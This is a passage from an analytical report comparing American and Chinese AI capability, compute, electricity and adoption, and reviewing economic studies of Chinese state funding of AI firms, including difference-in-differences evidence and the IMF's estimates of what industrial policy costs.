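The Next Web makes a second mistake when it writes that the gap fell to 2.7% from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The earlier figures are differences in scores on "major benchmarks", such as the share of questions a model gets right. Unlike those scores, the Arena ratings behind the 2.7% have no true zero. The gap did shrink after 2023, but subtracting 2.7 from the earlier figures doesn't measure by how much.

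Arena also has weaknesses. In a study cited by Stanford HAI, Singh and colleagues argue that some developers can test or swap several versions of a model out of public view, and that extra data from the site helps a model score better on it. A high score may therefore partly reflect tuning to Arena voters' preferences. Developers in both countries can do this, so the effect on the gap between the two countries is unclear.

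### Results from late 2026

The gap between the best American and Chinese models on Arena narrowed in the summer and then widened again. In the week to 2 August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 1,509 points and Alibaba's new Qwen 3.8 Max had 1,496, according to a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT Home (2026). With a 13-point lead, a model wins about 52 times in 100. In the week to 22 November, IT Home reported, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the best Chinese model with 1,488. The gap was 39 points, the same as in March.

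The gap may have narrowed less over the summer than it appeared to. Qwen 3.8 Max received its first score in August, and by November it had fallen 12 points to 1,484. Claude Opus 4.6 moved by only a few points over the same period, so the whole scale had not shifted much. New models start with few votes, so their early scores can be off by about as much as the summer gap.

Rank gives a different impression from points. Qwen 3.8 Max ranked fifth in August, but in November the best Chinese model ranked twenty-second. Many of the models above it were closely related to each other, such as several sizes of Gemini 4, so a company can push a rival far down the list by releasing more versions. An American reader could accurately cite the November ranks to describe a rout, and a Chinese reader could accurately cite the points to describe a near tie.

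A more serious problem is that Arena may no longer separate strong models very well. Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1,503 in November, the same score Claude Opus 4.6 had when it led in March, and the two models were still level. It seems much more likely that the questions people ask on Arena are now too easy to show the difference than that Anthropic made no progress in eight months. If so, a small gap between American and Chinese models on Arena is weak evidence of how they would compare on hard research or a week of programming.

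In another measure, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and calculates how long Chinese developers take to reach a level that an American model has already reached. Since 2023 the delay has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier of the index over that period was American. The average delay roughly matches the half-year gap that VandeHei reported.

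Some evidence suggests that the delay has been shorter lately. Epoch AI calculates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. That comparison does not separate countries, but Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. Four months can still mean a large difference in capability, which Epoch AI likens to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

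A delay is easier to interpret than a percentage of an Arena score, and it also suggests why China can spend less. The first company to reach a new level of capability pays for the experiments that fail. A company that arrives seven months later can read published research, study the finished product and skip some of the dead ends. It could spend much less without being better organised, and would lose some of that advantage if it took the lead. The national totals cannot be used to separate savings from following and savings from good policy.

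### Computing power

Comparing compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, avoids some of the problems with comparing spending, because a chip does the same number of calculations whoever paid for it. Using customs records and estimates of domestic production, Epoch AI calculates that 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. This ratio of about 7 to 1 matches the last row of the table. The agreement is encouraging, but it is to be expected if both ratios are roughly right, because chips account for much of what companies spend.

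Other methods give China different shares. In May 2025, Epoch AI's older list of large computing clusters gave the United States about three-quarters of the world total and China 15 percent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts by owner instead of location and gives Chinese companies just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. That figure excludes smuggled chips.

Smuggling could change that figure. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about a third of all the AI compute in the country. If it is right, the Chinese-owned share would be closer to 8 percent than 5.

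Even this leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which American rules generally allow, as Epoch AI points out. Some clusters inside China are probably missing from public data too. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems. China's true share could be well above 10 percent, but it would have to be several times that to threaten the American lead.

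A comparison of two data centres illustrates the size of that lead. Huawei runs one of China's biggest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and cost $6.4 billion. In November 2026, Epoch AI compared it with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, and found that Horinger had 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

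Huawei does not publish these numbers, so Epoch AI estimated them largely from satellite photographs. Bigger data centres need bigger cooling systems, so the cooling towers on a building give a rough idea of how much power the machines inside use. Blurred colours on a tower's fans suggest they were turning when the satellite passed over, so the building was probably in operation. Epoch AI then combined the power estimate with company statements, the supply of Huawei chips and a reported occupancy rate of about 76 percent for server racks in the area. An error in any of these would change the result, but only an enormous one would bring Horinger near Colossus 2.

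Horinger's capacity more than quadrupled in 14 months, from the equivalent of 19,000 H100s in June 2025. Epoch AI expects it to reach 141,000 by early 2028. Huawei's chip supply may limit China more than construction does. According to Epoch AI, Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if export controls keep Huawei from buying foreign memory chips.

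These figures are consistent with a modest version of the efficiency claim. Chinese developers have stayed about seven months behind American developers with perhaps a seventh of the computing power. But national computing power is a poor measure of what went into training the best models, because companies use a large part of it to answer customers' questions, and American companies have more paying customers. A fair comparison would need the full cost of developing each model, including failed experiments, which most companies keep secret.

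Counts of facilities are a poor substitute for compute because a small server hall and a giant campus each count as one. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to The Next Web. But China has about twice as many public or partly public AI supercomputers as North America.

### Electricity

China has the advantage in electricity. The usual measure is the reserve margin, the generating capacity a country has beyond its peak demand. The Next Web, drawing on the AI Index, reports that China's margin has never fallen below 80 percent. At that margin, a region with peak demand of 100 gigawatts has at least 180 gigawatts of generating capacity. The United States has a much smaller margin after decades of underinvestment in its grid, and the AI Index describes this as a possible bottleneck for new data centres.

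China's power margin is less secure than it appears because a growing share of the country's capacity is wind and solar, which may not be available when demand peaks. Spare capacity also helps AI only if it powers working chips.

China needs some of its extra electricity to make up for weaker chips. Horinger uses about 170 megawatts for its computing equipment, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent of computing power. A standard server with eight real H100s uses about 1.3 kilowatts per chip at full load. Huawei's equipment therefore uses about 60 percent more electricity for the same amount of computing, and the gap with Nvidia's newest chips would be larger, since the H100 dates from 2022. Many rankings compare data centres by power use, which makes China look stronger than a comparison by computing power would.

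### Robots and other counts

China also leads in factory robots, with 295,000 industrial robots installed in 2024 compared with 34,200 in the United States, according to The Next Web. China accounted for 54 percent of installations worldwide, up from 51.1 percent a year earlier. It has several times as many factory workers as the United States, so the difference per worker is much smaller.

Robot installations are a good measure of factory automation, a high priority for China's planners, but only an indirect measure of AI. Many industrial robots weld or lift along a path that an engineer programmed in advance, which doesn't require AI. The AI Plus targets are more ambitious, and measuring progress towards them would require a count of robots that use AI.

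Which country leads in research output depends on the measure. Chinese applicants filed 69.7 percent of the world's AI patents, while American organisations released 50 of the models that the AI Index classed as notable in 2025, compared with 30 from Chinese organisations. China's count of notable models had doubled from 15 a year earlier, while the American count grew more slowly. Patents are cheap to file, and local governments in China have often paid companies to file them. The list of notable models depends on its compilers' judgement.

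## Firm-level studies of state support

National spending totals don't show whether a particular fund or contract made a company do better. Economists try to find out by comparing state-supported companies with similar unsupported ones. Most such studies of AI firms use Chinese data because China has thousands of supported companies and keeps detailed registers of their owners, government contracts and software.

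### Difference-in-differences

Officials don't choose companies at random, so a supported company may do well because it was already promising. Researchers often address this problem with difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group affected by an event with the change in an unaffected group.

Suppose a city invests in ten AI start-ups at the end of 2020 and turns down ten similar ones. The table shows how many products the average start-up in each group released in a year.

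| | 2020 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded start-ups | 4 | 10 | +6 |
| Other start-ups | 5 | 9 | +4 |
| Difference | −1 | +1 | +2 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is that the funding led to two extra products a year. The funded start-ups' output grew by six products a year, but the other start-ups' growth suggests that four of those would have come without the money. Comparing the two groups only in 2023 would give an estimate of one.

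This works only if the two groups would have grown by the same amount without the money. Researchers usually check whether the groups grew at the same pace in earlier years. If they did, that supports the assumption but doesn't prove it. If the officials had heard that the ten start-ups were about to finish something good, part of the estimate reflects the officials' judgement rather than the effect of their money. The method also assumes that the investment did not affect the other start-ups. If the funded companies used the money to hire the others' engineers, the others would have grown less as a result, and the estimate would be too high.

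### Police contracts and facial recognition

*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) uses a version of this method to test whether government data helps AI firms. Facial recognition developers need many images of the same faces from different angles, and Chinese police street cameras supply them. A company that wins a police contract gets access to this video and may be able to reuse the data, or the algorithm trained on it, in products for shops and offices.

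Contract winners also gain money, reputation and political contacts, so comparing them with other companies would not isolate the effect of the data. The researchers therefore compared winners whose first police contract was in a prefecture with an above-median number of high-resolution cameras per person with winners whose first was in a prefecture below the median. Economists call this design triple differences because it adds a third comparison to the usual two.

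The study covers 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms, government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and the software that the firms registered with the industry ministry. Three years after their first police contract, firms in places with few cameras had added about 5.8 commercial products, adjusted for trends common to all the firms, while those in places with many cameras had added about 7.7. The difference of 1.9 products is about 20 percent of what the average firm had released before its contract. The firms with more data also produced 2.9 more products for government customers, so they did not neglect government work to serve private customers.

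The firms that won camera-rich contracts were older and better funded, and had already registered more software (an average of 27 products, compared with 21). But the two groups' output had followed similar paths before the contracts, and the result held when the researchers controlled for firms' age, finances and earlier output. They also tested whether more lucrative contracts, local connections or access to better markets explained the gap, and concluded that they did not.

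A neural network classified products as commercial or not, and it agreed with human labels on the intended customer only about 72 percent of the time, so some of the extra government products might have been counted as commercial. The network labeled a product commercial only when the description clearly indicated commercial customers, and requiring even more confidence did not change the result.

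This study is the strongest evidence that Chinese state action helped AI firms, but the help was a by-product of the police buying surveillance services. The study does not weigh the commercial gains against the loss of privacy. Its finding may not apply to chatbots, whose developers train them mainly on text and code that governments do not control.

### State venture funds and weaker firms

Two years later, three of the same economists and a fourth, Wenwei Peng, published the study of 1,863 government funds that produced the $184 billion estimate for AI. Beraja and colleagues had traced the money to individual companies, so they could compare the firms that state funds chose with those that private funds chose.

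Private venture funds cluster in the rich coastal provinces, and some poor provinces have almost none. The distribution of government funds matches that of AI firms much more closely and, if anything, over-represents poor provinces. In those provinces, a larger share of government money comes from funds based in the same place as the firm. Beraja and colleagues suggest that state funds provide capital where private funds are scarce, since China restricts where people can settle and a founder in an inland province can't always move to Shanghai to meet investors.

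The pattern fits that explanation, but a requirement to invest locally could explain it more simply. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary by a Stanford research centre, notes that many local funds have to invest in their own territory. Their money would then reach poor provinces whether or not those provinces had good companies that lacked funding.

State funds also chose firms with weaker records than private funds did. Before receiving any investment, privately backed firms had registered about three more software products than comparable firms without venture money, while state-backed firms had registered about one more. State-backed firms then grew faster in percentage terms, by a little over 500 percent compared with about 400 percent for privately backed firms. But by 2023 they had still registered only about 7 more products than unfunded firms,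 compared with about 18 more for privately backed firms.

A firm that starts small can show faster percentage growth while adding fewer products. A company that goes from one product to six grows by 500 percent, while one that goes from three to 15 grows by 400 percent but adds 12 products instead of five. Private funds may therefore have backed the more productive companies throughout, even though state-backed firms grew faster in percentage terms.

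This part of the study compares firms as they stood in 2023, adjusting for age, province and earlier software. It does not use difference-in-differences, so the researchers could not check whether the supported firms were already growing faster. The unfunded firms are also a poor comparison group. The average AI firm in the data had registered less than one product ever. Many of these firms probably do little or no software development, and almost any start-up that could interest an investor would outperform them.

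Selection could explain some of the growth even among funded firms. Investors meet the founders, see unfinished products and learn other things that don't appear in registers. Beraja and colleagues found signs of this among "hometown" funds, which are based in the same place as the firm. Firms with hometown state investors had much the same record before the investment as firms with state investors from elsewhere, but by 2023 they had registered about two more products. The researchers think local funds were better at spotting good companies. Local governments could also have helped the firms they invested in with land or contracts. But the advantage was even larger for private hometown funds, at about five products, and these funds have no land to offer, so local knowledge probably explains a good part of the hometown advantage.

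### What a software registration measures

Both studies measure success mainly by counting registered software. A registration shows that a company has written a program, but not that anyone bought it or that it was any good. DeepSeek's V3 and an app for booking meeting rooms could each count as one product.

Companies also have reasons to register software that few people use. Registered software counts towards the intellectual property that a Chinese firm needs to qualify for the 15 percent high-technology tax rate. A firm with a city government among its shareholders may want to show results before the officials leave their posts. If so, state-backed firms would register a larger share of the software they write, which would account for part of their apparent growth.

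The counts do contain some information. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman checked their records against the listing prospectus of Megvii, a large facial-recognition company, and the records contained all 103 of its software releases. Firms with more software also tended to have higher market values, and the effect of police data hardly changed when the researchers left out minor updates. These checks make it unlikely that the result for facial recognition comes from trivial registrations. They provide less evidence about the 9,623 AI firms in the study of state funds, many of which are in different businesses.

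### Do private investors follow the state?

Of those 9,623 firms, 4,115 also received private venture capital, and the state invested first in 71 percent of these. Beraja and colleagues think private investors treat a state investment as useful information, perhaps because officials know which firms will fit future policy.

The paper's best evidence comes from comparing direct and indirect investments. Private investment was 21 percentage points more likely to follow when a hometown government fund had invested in the firm directly than when state money had come through another fund from outside the area. The money is worth the same to the firm either way, so private investors seem to have cared about the government's choice of firm. The difference was also larger for firms with little software (23 points) than for firms with more (14 points), as one would expect if investors relied on the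 state's judgement when they had little other information.

The 71 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It leaves out the other 5,508 firms, which had state money but no private venture capital on record by 2023. State funds may also invest at an earlier stage, so they would usually come first even if private investors ignored their choices. And an investor could follow the state because a firm with official backing will find it easier to get permits and contracts. That would still be a response to state support, but it would not show that officials are good at finding strong companies.

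American evidence on the same question comes mostly from outside AI. In *Financing Innovation* (2017), Sabrina Howell studied US Department of Energy research grants to small businesses. Officials ranked the applicants, so she could compare firms that just won with firms that just missed out, which makes selection much less of a concern than in the Chinese studies. A first grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a firm's chance of later getting venture capital. Howell concluded that the money helped because firms used it to build and test prototypes, and that the government's approval mattered little. Beraja and colleagues infer something different about China, but they and Howell could both be right, because Chinese officials have far more influence over what happens to a company afterwards.

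### What fund managers think of state money

Companies and fund managers can turn down state money, so a government's portfolio depends on their choices as well as those of officials. Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2023), in *Investing with the Government*, ran an experiment to measure how much fund managers want state money. The paper calls these managers "firms", but they raise money from investors to put into start-ups and do not develop AI.

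The researchers worked with Zero2IPO, a Chinese company that provides data and services to the venture capital industry. In 2019, 688 fund managers each rated 20 hypothetical investors on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly varied the details of these investors, including their size, location and links to the government. The managers knew the investors were not real, but Zero2IPO gave them a reason to answer honestly by promising to use their ratings to introduce them to real ones. Because the details varied at random, a difference in ratings between state and private investors could not come from state investors being richer or preferring certain industries.

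On average, managers rated an investor with government ties 0.11 points lower than one without. Colonnelli and colleagues compared this penalty with the extra points managers gave to large investors, and estimated that the typical manager would give up nearly $70 million of potential investment to avoid an investor with government ties. This figure makes the dislike seem stronger than the ratings do. The average rating was about 6.4 and ratings typically varied by two points, so state investors were only a little less popular.

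The penalty also varied widely around the average. It was about 0.33 points for investors tied to the central government and 0.11 for provincial ones, while managers showed no clear dislike of local governments. Private managers accounted for all of the dislike, and those with the best records disliked state money most. Partly state-owned managers did not mind it. In a 2021 follow-up survey of 361 of the managers, the most common complaint was interference in investment decisions, and the most commonly cited advantage was support from local government.

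This may explain some of the pattern in the fund data. If the best private managers avoid state investors, state money will tend to reach weaker firms even when officials prefer stronger ones. A preference for poorer regions or local jobs would have the same effect. Researchers can't distinguish these causes using portfolio data, because the data include only deals that both sides accepted.

A parallel experiment with investors helps reconcile fund managers' dislike of state investors with the finding that private money follows the state. The 312 investors preferred managers who already had government backing by about 0.65 points, a stronger preference than for any other trait. A manager can therefore dislike having a state investor and still benefit, because it attracts others. Most of the 312 were state-owned, but the private investors answered similarly.

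The experiment measures what managers prefer, not how state-backed companies perform. It also covers mainly large, successful funds, which need the government's help least. A small fund in Guizhou might welcome the provincial government's support.

### Patents and the direction of research

Support can also change what companies work on. *Governmental Venture Capital and Startup AI Innovation* covers Chinese start-ups outside the core AI industry that received venture capital between 2010 and 2019. It matches state-backed start-ups with privately backed ones that had looked about as likely to get state money, then compares the two groups using difference-in-differences. The state-backed companies later filed significantly more AI patents. The effect was larger in the second half of the decade, when China had more AI policies, and smaller in regions with more corruption.

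This is better evidence than a simple comparison, and it suggests that state investors can steer ordinary companies towards AI, though it is less certain that the companies invented more. A logistics firm with a state shareholder has an obvious reason to describe its new routing software as AI, particularly after 2017. To address selection, the study also uses the number of government funds in a region to predict which start-ups would get state money. But regions with many government funds probably also have more grants, tax breaks and patent rewards, any of which could increase filings.

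Liu, Moshirian and colleagues, in *Innovation Policies and Inventors’ Productivity*, used a finer measure of patents and a much wider sample. They collected AI patents and national AI policies from 42 countries and followed individual inventors over time. They then used difference-in-differences to compare inventors in countries that had adopted a policy with inventors elsewhere. Each inventor serves as their own baseline, so lasting differences in talent or national culture don't affect the result.

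In this study, a patent counts as novel if its text has little in common with other AI patents from around the same time. Novel patents are more likely than others to become breakthroughs, but also more likely to receive no citations at all. After a country adopted an AI policy, its inventors filed more novel patents, both in number and as a share of their work. But they filed fewer patents overall than expected from the comparison group, and later patents cited their work less. Output, especially of breakthrough patents, began to recover about three years after the policy.

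The fall in output is relative to countries without a policy. If inventors in those countries went from ten patents to 14, and inventors in countries with a policy went from ten to 13, the estimated effect would be a loss of one patent even though both groups had filed more. Liu and colleagues think that inventors took on riskier projects, which take longer and often fail. Their results for individual countries fit this explanation, since countries with larger gains in novelty tended to have larger losses in output. In many European countries, however, both fell. The researchers suspect that European policies relied more on guidance and standards for trustworthy AI, which may have left inventors less freedom, but they do not separate that effect from other differences between Europe and elsewhere.

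The main findings hold when the researchers leave out the United States and China. That makes the findings more general, but they can't show which of the two systems works better. The researchers count both countries as having adopted an AI policy, although the United States relied more on research grants and fellowships, while China funded companies directly and built infrastructure. The adoption dates are also somewhat arbitrary. The researchers date American policy from a 2011 robotics programme and Chinese policy from the 2017 plan, but both governments kept adding measures afterwards.

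For the United States, Liu and colleagues could also identify patents from federally funded work, because American patents must list federal funding. These patents were more novel than others, and most did not lead to breakthroughs. This could mean that the government was paying for research too risky for companies or that it was simply choosing badly, and the failure rate alone can't distinguish the two.

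### The cost to the whole economy

None of these studies examines what state support cost the rest of the economy. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have tried to estimate this for all Chinese industrial policy. In *Industrial Policy in China*, Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025) estimate that cash subsidies, tax benefits, cheap credit and cheap land for favoured sectors cost about 4 percent of GDP a year. They also estimate that industrial policy lowers total factor productivity, the output a country gets from its labour and capital combined, by about 1.2 percent.

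The first number comes from an accounting exercise based on listed companies' financial reports and the land registry. Some forms of support, such as cash grants, are easy to value. For others, the researchers need to work out how much a company saved. If a favoured firm borrows 1 billion yuan at 3 percent when it would otherwise have paid 5 percent, the support is worth 20 million yuan a year.

The second number depends on misallocation, meaning output that a country loses because labour and capital are in firms that use them less productively than others would. Suppose an extra engineer would produce 1 million yuan of output a year at robot maker A and 1.2 million at robot maker B. If a subsidy allows A to hire ten engineers who would otherwise have worked at B, A produces 10 million yuan more a year, B produces 12 million less, and the country loses 2 million, although nobody is out of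 work.

Without such distortions, engineers and capital would tend to move to B until an extra engineer or unit of capital was worth about the same at both firms. Large, lasting gaps between firms suggest that something is preventing this. Garcia-Macia and colleagues use a structural model, a set of equations for how companies choose labour and capital, to estimate how closely industrial policy is linked to these gaps across a broad sample of firms. They find that subsidies tend to make favoured firms produce too much, while trade and regulatory barriers hold production down. The 1.2 percent is the combined effect on the economy's productivity.

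The two figures should not be added together, because most of the 4 percent is a transfer from the government to companies, while the 1.2 percent is lost production.

Neither figure isolates AI. China's GDP was about 135 trillion yuan in 2024, so 4 percent is more than 5 trillion yuan a year. The whole National AI Industry Investment Fund, at 60 billion yuan, is about 1 percent of that, so the estimate would hardly change even if support for AI were much more or much less wasteful than the average.

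The method may also suit AI less well than older industries. A start-up that hires 200 researchers two years before it has anything to sell would look very unproductive in a comparison of firms' current output, even if hiring them was a good long-term investment. The comparison would also leave out some benefits that officials care about, such as having a domestic supplier if the United States tightens its export controls.

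Still, other research on Chinese industry also finds signs that state support misallocates resources. *Policy and Misallocation* (Chen, Herrera and Lugauer, 2022) uses difference-in-differences to compare industries that the government had targeted with those it had not. Productivity gaps between firms widened in the targeted industries, a sign of misallocation that does not depend on the IMF's model. *China's Industrial Policy* finds that massive support for shipbuilding in the 2000s greatly increased investment and China's share of the world market, but also created large distortions, with more small producers and more idle capacity.

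A newer IMF study, *A New Wave of Industrial Policy in Asia-Pacific* (Arias, Georgieva and colleagues, 2026), covers the whole region from 2009 to 2024. It found that subsidies tended to raise exports, but the gains generally disappeared after three years. Countries became more competitive only in products where they were already competitive, and the typical firm's productivity tended to fall after its industry received support. Governments in the region often help industries that are already struggling, so some of that fall might have happened without the support. Support for more complex products increased investment but did not measurably raise productivity during the study period.

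### When supported firms gain and the country loses

The example of the two robot makers shows why these findings conflict less than they appear to. A researcher who applied difference-in-differences to A and B would see A gain 10 million yuan and B lose 12 million, and estimate the effect of the subsidy at 22 million. The estimate would correctly show that A did better than B because of the policy, but the country would be 2 million yuan a year poorer. The studies of state-backed AI firms could therefore be right about the firms without contradicting the IMF's estimate.

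Comparing the two companies can also understate the effect of the subsidy. If A releases an open-weight model that B builds into its own products, both companies gain, but B's gain is counted as growth that would have happened anyway. Engineers who train at A and later leave to start companies would have a similar effect.

State support for one Chinese AI firm probably hurts other firms in some ways and helps them in others. Good engineers and advanced chips are scarce, so a firm that gets more of them usually leaves less for others. But Chinese developers also publish many of their models, which other companies use for free. Nobody has measured the two effects together, so the firm-level studies can't be used to calculate a national gain or loss.

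The size of the effect probably also depends on the kind of support. The state could share the same police video with several firms at little extra cost, whereas an engineer or a chip can work for only one firm at a time. This gives some reason to expect that sharing data causes less misallocation than subsidising hiring or hardware, although the evidence on data comes from a single industry.

The studies also cannot easily measure the effect of support that reaches every firm. DeepSeek's money came from its owner's hedge fund, so a comparison of firms with and without state funding would count it as unfunded, and its success would make state funding look less effective. Many of Hangzhou's engineers studied at a public university, but so did the engineers at the state-funded firms, so comparing the two groups does not capture the university's contribution to either.

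## Surveys of AI use and public attitudes

State support could be worthwhile even if it doesn't produce better AI companies, provided it helps everyone else use AI. Chinese officials say this is happening. In November 2026, a planning official said China leads the world in the speed of its AI development and the scale of its AI use, according to CCTV News' *我国人工智能发展速度及应用规模全球领先* (2026). But China has 1.4 billion people, so it could easily have the most users even if a smaller share of its people use AI than in other countries.

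CSIS doubts that China has an advantage in diffusion. It compares three sources, and they disagree.

### Three sources, three answers

The survey most favourable to China came from SAS, an American company that sells analytics and AI software. In 2024 SAS hired the research firm Coleman Parkes to question 1,600 managers around the world who worked on generative AI or data analytics. Of the Chinese managers, 83 percent said their organisation used generative AI, compared with 65 percent of the Americans. But only 19 percent of the Chinese organisations had fully implemented it, compared with 24 percent of the American organisations. China's lead came from organisations that were still testing generative AI or had only partly introduced it.

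Managers who work on AI mostly belong to organisations that use it, so SAS's figures are too high for ordinary companies. The US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses of all sizes, found in 2025 that about 10 percent used AI to produce goods or services. When it changed the question to cover any business function, the share rose to about 17 percent.

McKinsey, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI, surveyed 1,491 people in 101 countries in July 2024 and published the results in March 2025. It found that 56 percent of respondents in Greater China, which includes Hong Kong and Taiwan, regularly used generative AI at work, compared with 57 percent in North America. These are shares of people, although CSIS at one point describes them as shares of organisations. In Greater China, 25 percent used it only for work and 31 percent used it both at work and outside, compared with 15 and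 42 percent in North America. If 150 of the respondents were in Greater China, the margin of error there would be about eight points, so the one-point gap would be too small to indicate a difference between the regions.

McKinsey's next edition, in November 2025, reported that 88 percent of respondents worldwide worked for organisations that regularly used AI in at least one business function. Because this figure measures use by employers, the increase from 56 or 57 percent does not show a trend.

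Microsoft, which also sells AI products, estimates AI use from Windows computer usage data rather than questionnaires. It estimated that 15.4 percent of people aged 15 to 64 in China and 26.3 percent in the United States used a generative AI product in the first half of 2025. CSIS converts these rates into about 150.4 million users in China and 57.9 million in the United States, so China had 2.6 times as many users despite its lower rate.

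The gap in rates has since widened. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports rates of 16.4 percent in China and 31.3 percent in the United States. Applied to the same populations, those rates give about 160 million users in China and 69 million in the United States, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. The American rate reached 33.0 percent in the second quarter, according to ITHome's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

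| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| SAS, organisations using generative AI, 2024 | 83% | 65% |
| SAS, organisations that had fully implemented it, 2024 | 19% | 24% |
| McKinsey, people regularly using it at work, July 2024 (Greater China and North America) | 56% | 57% |
| Microsoft, working-age people using it, first half of 2025 | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| Microsoft, working-age people using it, first quarter of 2026 | 16.4% | 31.3% |

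### How Microsoft counts Chinese users

*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains Microsoft's method. The method multiplies the share of Windows users who visit certain AI sites by an estimate of how many people have a computer or tablet. It then adds phone users, assuming that people divide their AI use between phones and computers as they do the rest of their internet use, and subtracts an estimate of the people who use both. For example, if 15 percent of a country's people use AI on a computer and 10 percent on a phone, the overlap is 1.5 percent and the total is 23.5 percent.

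This measure of AI use works less well for China than for the United States. The researchers warn that their Chinese data are incomplete. Their list of 19 AI services includes DeepSeek and the main chatbots of Baidu and Alibaba, but not ByteDance's Doubao, one of the most popular in China. The data may also miss many people who use AI mainly on their phones. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) adds that the measure leaves out AI features inside other software. This omission affects both countries, but it could matter more in China if people there mostly use AI inside shopping and messaging apps.

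The estimate also depends on the period. The 15.4 percent for China averages data going back to late 2024, before DeepSeek's breakthrough. Using a three-month average, Misra and colleagues found that China's share rose from 8 percent to 20 percent, or more than 195 million users, after DeepSeek's launch. The American share stayed at around 25 percent, so the gap had narrowed to about five percentage points by mid-2025.

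Microsoft then recorded a rise of only 0.1 percentage points in China in early 2026, the smallest of any economy in its table. Chinese official counts rose quickly over the same period. The state's internet information centre, CNNIC, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5 percent of the population. By mid-2026 there were more than 700 million, over half the population, according to People's Daily's *人工智能赋能千行百业（开局之年看规划落实进度条）* (2026). That is more than four times Microsoft's estimate for a few months earlier.

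In the United States, too, surveys produce higher figures than Microsoft's. In August 2025 the Real-Time Population Survey, which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming use to track AI use, found that about 55 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, roughly double Microsoft's estimate. This survey is a fairer comparison for CNNIC's count than Microsoft's American figure is.

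On that comparison, the United States was well ahead in mid-2025. China may have caught up since, especially as its figure covers the whole population, including small children and the very old. However, the two surveys define users differently, a state agency produced the Chinese one, and American use has presumably grown too. China almost certainly has more users, but it is unclear which country now has the higher rate of use.

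The kinds of work people do could explain much of the gap in Microsoft's data. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* roughly estimates that 72 percent of Chinese workers have jobs that require their physical presence, such as construction or delivery, compared with 47 percent of Americans. Dividing Microsoft's early 2026 rates by the remaining shares, 28 percent in China and 53 percent in the United States, gives about 59 percent for both countries. The match is partly coincidence, since students and factory workers use chatbots too, but it suggests that Chinese office workers may use AI about as much as American ones.

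### The planning commission's 80 percent

An official at China's planning agency, the NDRC, said that the "overall penetration rate" of AI in key industries has passed 80 percent, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). *我国人工智能相关产业今年增速将超30%* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) reports that the same official had already given the figure in July.

The NDRC does not appear to have published a definition. None of these reports lists the key industries or explains whether the 80 percent refers to companies, factories, output or something else. Suppose an industry has 1,000 companies and the ten largest make 80 percent of its products. If only those ten use AI, the penetration rate is 1 percent by number of companies and 80 percent by output.

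Another official figure is much lower. In March 2026 the industry minister said more than 30 percent of manufacturers above a minimum size were using AI at the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). The minimum is normally 20 million yuan in annual revenue. Both figures could be accurate if the NDRC counts by output or includes banks and internet companies, but only the minister's figure makes clear which companies it covers.

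The 80 percent "penetration" figure probably measures something different from "integration" in the AI Plus targets, since otherwise China would have passed its 70 percent target for 2027 well ahead of time. The figure can't be compared with any American statistic, and until the NDRC explains what it measures, it is poor evidence that China is ahead.

Chinese statisticians ask companies about AI directly. Wei (2026) describes a survey of 200 manufacturers in Hefei on the main obstacles to using AI. Hefei has heavily supported its AI industry, so its factories are not typical. A similar national survey with a published questionnaire would be much more useful than the 80 percent figure.

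### Can a government order adoption?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has made the best-known case against assuming that China will lead in AI diffusion. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that countries have gained more from spreading technologies such as machine tools and electricity through many industries over decades than from inventing them or dominating the most prominent new industry. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead economically, partly because it trained many ordinary mechanical engineers who could put new machines to use across manufacturing.

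In an earlier article, *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power*, Ding found that China ranked much lower on measures of diffusion than on measures of innovation. Adoption is hard to order from above. A ministry can choose ten laboratories and fund them, but adoption depends on hundreds of thousands of companies each finding a use for AI, hiring someone who understands it and changing how their staff work. Governments can help by training more engineers, but that takes years. CSIS points to another weakness, that relatively few Chinese companies use cloud computing. Cloud services make AI easier to install and upgrade across a business.

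Supporters of AI Plus reply that the programme doesn't rely on orders alone. Brookings sees state support as one reason Chinese companies are quickly putting AI into cars, phones and robots. In Yicai's *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系，细化落实重点行业实施方案* (2026), the NDRC says it starts with specific dangerous or tedious jobs, such as mining and work at height, so that other companies can see AI working. For whole industries, including energy and health care, it sets up pilot bases that supply computing power, models and data and help write common standards. Xinhua counts more than 30 of these bases.

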